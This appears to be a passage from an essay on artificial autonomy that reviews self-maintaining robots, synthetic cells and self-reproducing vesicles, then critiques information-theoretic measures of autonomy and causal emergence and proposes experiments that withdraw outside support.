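The evidence for Pask's ear is thin. It comes mostly from his own brief accounts, which give little detail about how many devices he grew or how often the training worked. The evolved radio makes it more believable that a physical system can acquire a sensor no one planned, but it does not confirm Pask's result.

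If the ear worked as Pask said, then unlike the homeostat, it had a precarious structure whose shape emerged from its own activity. But Pask decided what the threads had to do to get current. He also reported growing a magnetic field sensor in the same kind of device. Hearing was no better for the threads than detecting magnetism, because whichever response he rewarded would keep them from dissolving.

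### A robot with its sensors swapped

In 2000, Di Paolo applied Ashby's idea to a simulated robot with a light sensor and a motor on each side, connected by a small neural network. Each neuron had a target range of activity. Its incoming connections changed only when its activity left that range, and they kept changing according to evolved rules until the activity returned.

Di Paolo evolved robots that approached lights while their neurons mostly stayed within range. He then swapped the left and right sensors, so a robot that had turned toward a light on its left now turned right and moved away. The swap pushed neurons out of their ranges, which changed the connections, and some robots eventually began to approach lights again, although they had never encountered swapped sensors during their evolution. *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes* (2010) describes Di Paolo's model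 as a minimal replication of a 1962 psychological experiment in which a person adapted to altered vision. It uses a related model to investigate whether the same instability could help an already adapted agent switch between different ways of behaving.

The robot's recovery is more impressive than the homeostat's because the robot regains a useful behaviour, not just a steady reading. But it depends on a link between light and neural stability that evolved under Di Paolo's selection criteria. If he had selected robots whose neurons were stable when they fled from lights, the robots that recovered after their sensors were swapped would have gone back to fleeing. A neuron also isn't destroyed when it leaves its stable range. Di Paolo himself criticized the model because the experimenter, not the robot, had chosen that range.

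### Habits in a simulated robot

One way to avoid setting such bounds is to let the robot's behaviour maintain the mechanism that produces it. In *Towards modelling social habits*, Bedia, Heras-Escribano and colleagues (2019) quote Barandiaran's definition of a habit, which requires a way of behaving and its underlying mechanism to depend on each other for their stability. In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) simulate a robot that has such habits but no task.

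As the robot moves, its controller stores records of the state of its sensors and motors and how the motors were changing. When the robot returns close to a recorded state, the record pushes the motors to change as they did before. Each record has a weight that determines how strongly it pushes. The weight falls steadily over time and rises whenever the robot is near the recorded state.

Suppose a record loses 1 unit of weight every second and gains 10 units for each second the robot spends near it. The robot moves back and forth in front of a light, and each cycle brings it near the record for one second. If a cycle takes 8 seconds, the record gains 10 units and loses 8, for a net gain of 2. If a cycle takes 12 seconds, the record loses a net 2 units, and the habit slowly fades. With these numbers, a habit must repeat at least every 10 seconds to persist.

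In the simulations, some patterns of movement persisted because they kept returning the robot to the states that had produced them. Patterns that recurred too rarely decayed. The persistent patterns also depended on the robot's body and surroundings. Without the light, the same movements would produce different sensor readings and might no longer activate the same records. In later simulations with this kind of controller, habits formed spontaneously, and which ones formed depended on how the robot's movements affected what it sensed.

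The records in a habit depend on one another. Those for each half of a cycle bring the robot to the other half. If the records for one half faded, the robot would leave the cycle and the rest would fade too. This mutual dependence is a form of closure, and it is precarious within the simulation. The model is the clearest attempt to build sensorimotor autonomy, the kind that enactive theorists locate in networks of habits.

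The model still lacks adaptivity. Its records respond to what the robot does, but nothing detects that a habit is weakening and acts to save it. The records also all do much the same job, so they are less differentiated than a membrane and an enzyme. If the habit disappears, the robot remains and can form another.

Other researchers can test these claims more easily than Pask's. Gillard, Fix and Dutech (2022), in *[Re] Modeling habits as self-sustained patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, reimplemented the model and released their code.

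### Robots that digest food

A simulated robot needs no energy of its own. Roboticists in Bristol tied the behaviour of physical robots more closely to energy by using *microbial fuel cells*, in which bacteria break down food and release electrons that produce a current. *Energetically autonomous robots* (Ieropoulos, Melhuish and Greenman, 2004) describes the first of these robots, EcoBot-I, which ran on glucose and had no conventional power supply.

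Its successor, EcoBot-II, used bacteria from sewage sludge in its fuel cells. Its builders tested sugar, fruit and dead flies as fuel. The cells produced so little power that the robot had to store electricity before each action. In endurance tests by Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, it ran for 12 days, moving toward light, measuring the temperature and sending the readings by radio about every 14 minutes. But people had to feed it, and it could not get rid of its waste. In *Artificial symbiosis*, Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues claim only "some partial form of energetic autonomy" for it.

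EcoBot-III, a robot from 2010, collected food and water, digested the food, and expelled the waste. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues report that it ran for seven days on sludge before a mechanical failure. It extracted only about 1% of the energy in its food. People still had to supply the sludge and the enclosure where the robot collected it, and the robot could not repair the fault that stopped it.

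These robots come closer to self-maintenance than a robot that drives to a charger, because their bacteria will eventually die without food. EcoBot-III's feeding helps keep the bacteria alive, and the bacteria power its feeding. The motors and pumps need the bacteria's electricity to run, but they and the frame would still exist without it, so they are not part of this loop.

One could argue that only the bacteria in EcoBot-III are autonomous. Relying on microbes doesn't rule out autonomy, since cows need them to digest grass and still have norms of their own. But a cow uses the products of digestion to rebuild its muscles and stomach, while EcoBot-III uses them only to run a body that people built. Ieropoulos was describing operational autonomy when he told Scientific American that EcoBot-III "performs the task we design it to do".

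### Cells that make some of their own parts

Chemists can instead start with systems that produce some of their own material but do very little. One approach is to put DNA and purified molecular machinery inside *liposomes*, small bubbles with membranes of fatty molecules called lipids. Barandiaran's theoretical protocell had to produce only four kinds of molecule, but a cell that works like a bacterium also has to make the enzymes that make everything else.

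Earlier attempts to make liposomes grow and divide relied heavily on intervention by researchers. *Reconstituting alternative life using the test-bed of cell-free systems* describes one in which researchers copied the DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling the liposomes, then added material for new membranes. In another, a chemical reaction inside the liposomes made them divide, but the daughter liposomes stayed attached until researchers separated them with a laser.

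Restrepo Sierra, Ramirez Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and lipid biosynthesis*, made a piece of DNA with six genes to combine two processes that a cell needs. Two of the genes encode proteins that copy the DNA, and the other four encode enzymes that turn supplied ingredients into a membrane lipid. At 34 °C, a central stretch of the DNA multiplied about tenfold.

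Among more than 34,000 liposomes examined under a microscope, both processes worked in about 8%, and nearly three quarters of those came from one of the five samples. After 16 hours, the new lipid made up an estimated 0.7% of the total, and the liposomes showed no detectable growth. Doubling a membrane would take about 140 times as much new lipid. The DNA did not encode ribosomes, the large molecular machines that make proteins, so the researchers had to supply these too.

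SpudCell, announced in July 2026 by Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their colleagues at the University of Minnesota, completes a full cycle of growth and division. Its genome has about 90,000 DNA base pairs on seven rings, according to the University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026). The cell makes a protein that sits in its membrane and attracts smaller liposomes filled with supplies. When a liposome fuses with the cell, it adds membrane and releases its contents inside. To divide, the cell crowds proteins onto its surface until the stress splits the membrane.

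Hunt (2026) reports in *Scientists say they have built a cell from scratch* that the cells last for about five generations, each taking about 12 hours at 30 °C. The paper had not been peer-reviewed when the team announced the result. The researchers also split the cells mechanically in some experiments, as The Brighter Side of News reports in *First-ever synthetic cell grows, divides, replicates and could revolutionize biology*, so not all five generations show unaided division.

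Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) reports that the cell's genome has no genes for metabolism, and that liposomes deliver enzymes and ribosomes as well as sugar and lipids. The ribosomes come from *E. coli*. Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?* gives two possible reasons why the cells fail. One is that repeated division spreads the ribosomes too thin. With no fresh supply, five divisions would leave each cell with 1/32 of the original number on average. The other is faulty inheritance, since only about 30% of the cells still have a complete genome after five rounds. If the losses were equal in every round, about 79% of complete cells would pass on a complete genome each time (0.79⁵ ≈ 0.31).

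SpudCell contains a loop of dependence, in which the membrane protein brings in ribosomes and the ribosomes make more of the protein. Adamala's team gave some cells a genetic change that increased production of this protein, and after five generations these cells had outcompeted the originals. Their advantage was greater when supplies were scarce. On Bickhard's theory, the protein therefore serves a function for the cell, even though the team chose it.

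*Scientists just created the most lifelike cell ever made in a lab* (Guenot, 2026) reports that experts do not consider SpudCell "truly autonomous". Theories of autonomy support this judgment because SpudCell does not regenerate its ribosomes. Closure of constraints allows a cell to import sugar, but ribosomes are constraints, which the cell must regenerate itself. A tapeworm also gets complex nutrients ready-made, but it builds its own ribosomes. SpudCell is more like a virus in this respect, since it relies on ribosomes made by other organisms.

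In *A self-replicating artificial module-genome that generates bacterial chromosome replication system in vitro* (July 2026), Yamagishi, Sonoyama and colleagues made a ring of DNA that encodes all 26 proteins of a system for copying it. The ring has about 53,000 base pairs and can copy itself outside a living cell. But it needs ribosomes to make those proteins, and Engelhart told Scientific American that getting ribosomes to assemble from scratch is a whole field in itself.

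### Vesicles without biochemistry

A simpler system might avoid the problem by having no ribosomes. In *Self-reproduction as an autonomous process of growth and reorganization*, Katla, Lin and Pérez-Mercader (2025) made vesicles, or tiny hollow sacs, from synthetic polymers instead of biological molecules. They mixed a few ingredients in water and shone green light on them, which drove a reaction that joined small molecules into chains. These chains assembled into vesicles. Inside the vesicles, the chains kept growing until some squeezed out through the membrane and formed new vesicles nearby.

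New vesicles might also have formed directly from loose molecules in the water, so the researchers filtered the mixture and exposed each part to pulses of light for 12 hours. The vesicles caught by the filter multiplied, but none appeared in the liquid that passed through. This is good evidence that the new vesicles came from existing ones. The process continues until the ingredients run out or the light stops.

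*Degradation, Osmosis and the Emergence of Basic Functionalities* (Lin and Pérez-Mercader, 2026) describes a related system of vesicles that runs on blue light and needs oxygen. The oxygen breaks down some of the molecules, the fragments draw in water, and the vesicle swells until its membrane ruptures. It then contracts, reseals and grows again, sometimes through several cycles. The material it releases can form new vesicles. The vesicles also move toward the centre of the light beam.

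Lin and Pérez-Mercader call these systems autopoietic. This is partly right, because reactions inside a vesicle make molecules for its boundary, and the boundary keeps the reacting mixture together. But the vesicles do not make the light-absorbing catalyst that drives the reaction. The exception that Varela and colleagues made for permanent components does not cover the catalyst, because the light gradually destroys it. The vesicles' movement toward light is not clearly adaptive either. Differences in surface tension cause it, and there is no evidence that a vesicle moves differently when its ingredients run low.

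Some laboratory droplets are more plainly precarious. *DNA affects the phenotype of fuel-dependent coacervate droplets* (2026) discusses droplets whose building blocks stay active only while a chemical fuel keeps reactivating them. The droplets grow when fuel is plentiful and dissolve when it runs out. Needing fuel does not make them self-producing, just as it does not make a flame self-producing.

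### Regulation and self-production

| System | What its activity maintains | What people supply or fix | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostat | Magnet positions | Units, switches and limits | Ashby |
| Pask's ear | Metal threads | Solution, current and training | Pask |
| Light-seeking robot | Neural activity | Body, neurons and limits | Di Paolo |
| Simulated habits | Records that produce the habit | Body, controller and decay rate | The habit, if habits can have norms |
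| EcoBot-III | Bacteria that power it | Body, first bacteria, food and repairs | Designers, and the bacteria for themselves |
| SpudCell | DNA and some proteins | Ribosomes, many enzymes and lipids | Partly the cell |
| Light-driven vesicles | Membrane material | Ingredients, catalyst and light | Partly the vesicle |

The homeostat and Di Paolo's robot keep variables in range by changing what they do when one leaves its limits, but neither produces any of the parts involved. SpudCell and the vesicles produce some of their own parts, but there is no evidence that they detect an approaching failure and act to avoid it. Unlike *E. coli*, none of the seven clearly combines self-production with adaptivity.

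Among the machines, simulated habits have the best claim to norms of their own, but only if a pattern of behaviour can have norms when the body producing it has nothing at stake. For theorists who require metabolism, SpudCell is the better candidate. Its dependence on outside ribosomes does not show that it has no norms, since a patient on a ventilator also depends on outside support and still has norms. But the patient's cells make their own ribosomes and enzymes, while SpudCell has at most a few functions within an organization whose missing parts people have to keep supplying.

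If chemists solved the ribosome problem and a descendant of SpudCell made all its own machinery from simple nutrients, the cell would have constitutive autonomy but would not necessarily be an agent. The enactive account also requires an agent to regulate its exchanges with its environment, and a cell that floated in a rich broth without ever adjusting those exchanges would not qualify. If the chemists added genes for a motor and for receptors that responded to both food and falling energy, the cell could meet this requirement as a bacterium does.

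Whether the cell would be artificial depends on what "artificial" means. An artificial diamond is a real diamond that people made, whereas an artificial flower is not a flower. The cell would be artificial in the way the diamond is, so it could be both an artificial agent and an autonomous one. But if "artificial agent" is reserved for things whose norms come entirely from their designers, the term excludes the cell and anything else with norms of its own, and no experiment could produce an autonomous artificial agent.

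Such a cell would show that people can make something autonomous, but not that a robot or a program could be autonomous, because the cell's molecules would make one another, while transistors and motors do not. Many practical uses do not require this ability. The bioengineer Michael Jewett told Scientific American that drug delivery and diagnostics could use systems that never rebuild themselves. His laboratory has made a cell-free test that changes colour in contaminated water and only has to work once.

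## How autonomy and emergence are measured

Judging how much of itself SpudCell maintains means checking its parts one by one, and people who disagree about what counts as a part will reach different answers. A numerical measure could make such comparisons depend less on judgement. It would have to distinguish a system that determines its own next action from one driven by its surroundings. It would also have to allow a low score for a system that theorists call autonomous, or it could not meet Gonzalez and Pessoa's demand for a theory that evidence could refute.

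### Predicting a system from its own state

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: An Information Theoretic Perspective*, proposed measuring how much one can learn about a system's next state from its present state, if one already knows what its surroundings have been doing. In the simplest version, only the present state of the surroundings counts:

A = I(S′; S | E) = H(S′ | E) − H(S′ | S, E)

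Here S is the system's present state, S′ is its next state, and E is the state of its surroundings. H(S′ | E) is the uncertainty about the next state, in bits, for someone who knows only the surroundings. H(S′ | S, E) is the uncertainty that remains once they also know the system's present state.

Two simple devices, each with two positions, get different scores:

- A relay copies a random input, so its next position is whatever the input is now. Anyone who knows the input has no uncertainty left to remove, and the relay scores 0 − 0 = 0 bits.
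- A switch starts on or off at random and then flips at every step, whatever happens around it. The surroundings give no clue to its next position, but its present position settles the question, so it scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

The scores correctly show which device is driven by its surroundings. But the switch is not an agent in the enactive sense, because it does not regulate its exchanges with its surroundings, and its flipping does not help keep it in existence. A coin lying on a table does not even flip, but it also scores 1 bit if it landed at random and nobody touches it, because its next face can be predicted from its present one. The coin is a one-bit memory, and Bertschinger reports in a 2009 research summary that autonomy, measured in this way, is closely related to memory.

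The coin scores one bit only because it landed at random. If everyone knows that it landed heads, there is no uncertainty to remove and it scores 0, even though the coin itself is the same. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect in one experiment, where choosing the starting states at random instead of fixing them changed the scores considerably, at least during the first half of training.

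### When influence runs both ways

A system can also affect its surroundings, which complicates the formula. Suppose the flipping switch controls a lamp that always shows the switch's previous position. Because the switch returns to the same position every two steps, the lamp also shows the switch's next position. If the lamp counts as the surroundings, the switch's score falls from 1 bit to 0, even though the lamp has no effect on the switch.

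When a system fully controls its surroundings, Bertschinger and colleagues therefore leave the surroundings out and use I(S′; S), which restores the switch's one bit of autonomy. If the system and its surroundings affect each other, a correlation between them could come from either. They resolve this with a causal version of the measure, which requires knowing how the parts affect one another. For instance, an experimenter who set the lamp by hand would find that this had no effect on the switch.

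Some cases remain ambiguous even then. A lamp with a push button switches on or off when someone presses the button and otherwise stays as it is. If there is a 50% chance of a press at each step, neither the lamp's present state nor whether the button is pressed helps predict its next state alone, but together they determine it. The lamp scores 1 bit on the first formula and 0 on the second.

Ingel and colleagues address this with *partial information decomposition*, which divides the information about the next state into what only the system supplies, what only the surroundings supply, what either could supply, and what they supply only in combination. The lamp's bit belongs entirely to the last category. The researchers suggest that autonomy may depend on what only the system supplies, which would give the lamp 0 and the flipping switch 1.

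The researchers also tested the measures on reinforcement-learning agents that had to reproduce a repeating pattern, 2, 1, 1. An agent could see the pattern in some rounds and had to remember it in others. The researchers trained 30 agents at each of 11 levels of concealment. When the pattern was usually hidden, the agent's memory supplied most of the information about its own next state. The researchers then replaced about a fifth of the visible symbols with wrong ones. Under this noise, success rose with the amount of information that only the memory supplied, most clearly where the pattern was usually hidden.

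The measure can therefore predict how well an agent will cope with unreliable observations. It does not show whose standard the agent is following, since the researchers chose the pattern and the reward. In another of their experiments, an agent collected food from the corners of a grid. In one version, the best policy was always to go after the food, and once the agent had learned this, the information supplied only by its internal state was zero. An animal that always headed for the nearest food would score zero for the same reason, even if it badly needed to eat.

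### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses similar mathematics to ask whether a coarser description of a system can capture its causes better than a detailed one. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) uses a quantity called *effective information*, which is how much a system's state would reveal about its next state if the system were set to each of its possible states with equal probability.

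*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) gives an example of a system with four states. From any of the first three, the system moves to each of those three with probability 1/3. The fourth state always leads back to itself.

- In the full description, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. Knowing the present state leaves no uncertainty if it is the fourth, and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, if it is one of the others. On average, 0.75 × 1.58 ≈ 1.19 bits remain, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.
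- If the first three states count as one, there are two states and each always leads to itself. The uncertainty is 1 bit, and knowing the present state removes all of it, so the effective information is 1 bit.

Hoel calls a gain in effective information from grouping a system's parts *causal emergence*. It does not require randomness. In one of his examples, six logic gates that follow fixed rules have 2.43 bits of effective information, and grouping them raises this to 3 bits.

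Critics object to the equal probabilities, which give the three random states three quarters of the weight in the full description but only half in the merged one. If someone instead set the original system to its fourth state half the time and to each of the others one time in six, the full description would also have 1 bit (1.79 − 0.79). Merging the states changed how often each state is set in the imagined experiment, but it revealed no influence that was missing from the four states.

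Hoel's comparison with communication channels supports this reading. No choice of settings could send more than 1 bit through the four-state system, and merging the states is a code that reaches this limit. He defends equal probabilities by comparing them to a randomized trial, where the result should reflect the treatment and not how often people receive it. That is a good reason to treat the options within a description equally, but it does not determine which description to use. So the gain does not refute Kim's exclusion argument, although it helps explain why scientists often find coarse descriptions more useful.

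*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) acknowledges the criticism of equal probabilities and adds that the original theory picked out only one scale. The new theory is based on how sufficient and necessary causes are for their effects. For example, a thermostat can read 20 °C under countless arrangements of air molecules, so the reading requires that temperature but no particular arrangement. The theory moves in steps from the most detailed description of a system to a coarser one, and measures how much, if at all, each step improves sufficiency and necessity.

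The four-state system scores 0.41 on one of the new theory's measures, which runs from 0 to 1. Merging two of the random states raises the score to 0.58, and merging all three raises it to 1. Hoel still gives equal probability to the states at each scale. Choosing the fourth state half the time would raise the four-state score only to 0.5, so changing the probabilities no longer removes the entire gain from merging. But this is partly because the new score is relative to the number of states, so distinctions that make no difference lower it.

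### Choosing a higher level

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) sets two requirements for merging states into a useful description. The merged states should reproduce the system's dynamics, and each should be a good enough stand-in for the states it summarizes. Merging the three random states meets the first requirement exactly, because whether the system stays in the group does not depend on which of the three it is in. Merging the third and fourth states would not, because only the third can lead to the first or second.

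A level is *self-contained* if finer detail does not improve predictions of its behavior. For example, a programmer can work out which instruction a program will carry out next from the program's state, without measuring the voltages in the chip. A self-contained level can therefore run on a physical system that it does nothing to maintain.

According to *Emergence* (2025), a review, Hoel's original theory requires someone to choose in advance how to merge states, or to search for the way that gives the most effective information. Rosas and colleagues proposed an alternative based on partial information decomposition. Broadly, it identifies information about the future that a whole carries but its parts do not. Suppose two coins land randomly at every step, except that the number of heads always stays even or always stays odd. Seeing one coin doesn't help predict how either will land next,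 but seeing both reveals whether the next number of heads will be even. According to the review, someone must still specify the higher-level variable to apply this method.

The coins have an emergent property in this sense, but neither coin helps to maintain the other. The same is true of the states in Hoel's example. These measures can detect that a whole is informative about its future without detecting organizational emergence.

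### Agents that behave alike

Two agents can do equally well at a task and still work differently inside. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, investigated which measures detect this difference. She evolved simulated agents with small networks of sensors, motors and at most four hidden units. Each agent had to follow a path on which symbols marked left and right turns. In the first task, the two symbols had fixed meanings. In the second, their meanings varied at random between trials, so an agent had to work them out and remember them. The third task used four symbols with varying meanings.

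Albantakis ran the evolution 50 times for each task and took one agent from each final generation. All 50 agents in the first task completed every path, as did 31 in the second and 16 in the third. In all three tasks, some of these 97 agents had hidden units that acted on one another in loops, while others had units whose signals ran only one way. Two agents in the third task evolved to finish the paths without using the turn symbols.

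She calculated Bertschinger and colleagues' measure in two ways, using the last four sensor readings to represent the surroundings. The first used only states that occurred during the task. Agents scored close to 0 in the first task and about 1 bit in the others, with little variation within a task. The extra bit probably reflected their memory of what the symbols meant, so the score depended more on the task than on the individual agent. For the second calculation, she considered what would happen if someone set the units to each possible state. Scores then varied considerably between agents that did the same task.

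Albantakis also calculated *integrated information*, written Φ, which measures how much a system's parts constrain one another. Roughly, Φ is how much difference it makes to divide the system where the division matters least. Two switches that flip independently would score 2 bits on Bertschinger and colleagues' measure, but their Φ is zero because separating them changes nothing. Φ was also zero for every agent without loops between its hidden units. Another measure, the share of an agent's movements that its hidden units caused directly, did not correlate with the other proposed measures of autonomy.

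She concludes that systems with equivalent behaviour can differ widely in autonomy. That follows if autonomy depends on internal causal structure, but the experiment can't establish that it does. Φ is zero by definition in a network whose signals run only one way, however well the agent performs. The more informative result is that the candidate measures often disagree. The experiment had no independent way to tell which agents were autonomous. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, proposed empowerment as a nearly universal utility function, but measuring it would not show which agents were autonomous either.

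Albantakis also argues against discounting memory altogether. As we account for more of the past surroundings, the measure of Bertschinger and colleagues may eventually capture only random noise in the system. By that standard, a woman who acts on what she learned as a child would seem less autonomous the more we learned about her childhood.

One advantage of Φ over the earlier measure is that it can be used to look for the boundary between a system and its surroundings, since the set of elements with the highest value counts as the system. The earlier measure needs someone to draw that boundary, a "seemingly innocent" distinction that Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues themselves questioned in a working paper. Φ can also help researchers choose a scale. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) simulated an agent that catches blocks of some sizes and avoids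 others. Its network has 72 logic gates, most of them grouped into five modules, and Φ is higher for the modules than for the gates. The researchers built the modules to hide their inner workings, so the example shows that Φ can peak at a higher level but not that it usually does.

### What a transition table leaves out

Bertschinger and colleagues tried their measure on gliders and on the 1974 model of autopoiesis, so researchers can at least apply it to systems that might produce themselves. Albantakis says that her study does not address self-maintenance, because each agent's network stays fixed. She adds that researchers could apply some of the measures to a description of self-maintaining processes. But two systems can share such a description even if only one is precarious.

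Suppose two enzymes protect each other from breaking down, so that both last until the next step if both are present now, and otherwise neither does. There are four possible states: both present, only the first, only the second, and neither. If all four starting states are equally likely, the next state is "both" with probability 1/4 and "neither" with probability 3/4, which is 0.81 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the present state removes all of it, so the effective information is 0.81 bits. Merging the three states that lead to "neither" leaves two states, and if these are treated as equally likely, the effective information rises to 1 bit.

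Hoel's four-state example has exactly these scores, although nothing in it is at risk. An engineer could also wire two relays so that each stays on only while both are on. The relays would have the same transition table as the enzymes, and so the same score on any measure calculated from that table. The table uses the same state for a relay that is off but still there and an enzyme that no longer exists. Effective information also doesn't measure whether one state is better than another, since swapping the labels "alive" and "dead" would leave the score unchanged.

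### Removing outside support

An experimenter can look for the missing difference by interfering with the physical system. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, offer a basis for this. They include persistence among eight dimensions of agency, and contrast the passive persistence of rocks with that of organisms, which regenerate their own constraints. One can turn this contrast into two experiments:

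- Damage a component, prevent any outside repair, and see whether the rest of the system restores it.
- Stop the rest of the system, keep outside conditions the same, and see whether the component decays.

The first experiment tests for self-maintenance and the second for precariousness. With the numbers used earlier, Barandiaran's protocell would pass both. If an experimenter removes 500 of its 10,000 membrane molecules and production continues at the same rate, the membrane regains half of them in about 69 minutes. If she also blocks production, the membrane shrinks to 9,000 molecules and tears within six minutes.

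A data centre that keeps three copies of a file, and replaces any damaged copy from the other two, would pass only the first experiment. If someone stopped the replacement program, the copies could still last for years.

Repeating both experiments on every component would produce a map of which parts depend on which. This map could count against a claim of autonomy. SpudCell would fail if the experimenter withheld ribosomes, while a descendant that made its own would not. The agent that rents a server might replace a lost customer, but it could not replace a broken server without the hosting company. A software agent could perhaps rewrite its lost notes, but if it restored its weights from a backup, the backup would be outside support, and the experimenter should remove that too.

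When testing whether a system can maintain itself, the hardest decision is what to take away. A bacterium dies without sugar, but this does not show that it lacks autonomy. Closure of constraints suggests continuing to supply energy and raw materials but withholding ready-made constraints. Applied strictly, this rule would count against people, because the human body cannot make several vitamins that help enzymes work without being used up in the reaction. A score for how much of itself a system restores would therefore be more useful than a pass or fail. The damage should also resemble ordinary wear, since people regrow skin but not a lost arm.

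Testing for adaptivity requires a third experiment, in which the experimenter gradually reduces something the system needs and watches whether the system changes its behavior before it fails. With the light-driven vesicles, the experimenter could let their ingredients run low and film them under a microscope. If they moved the same way as when well supplied, their movement toward light would not be a response to danger.
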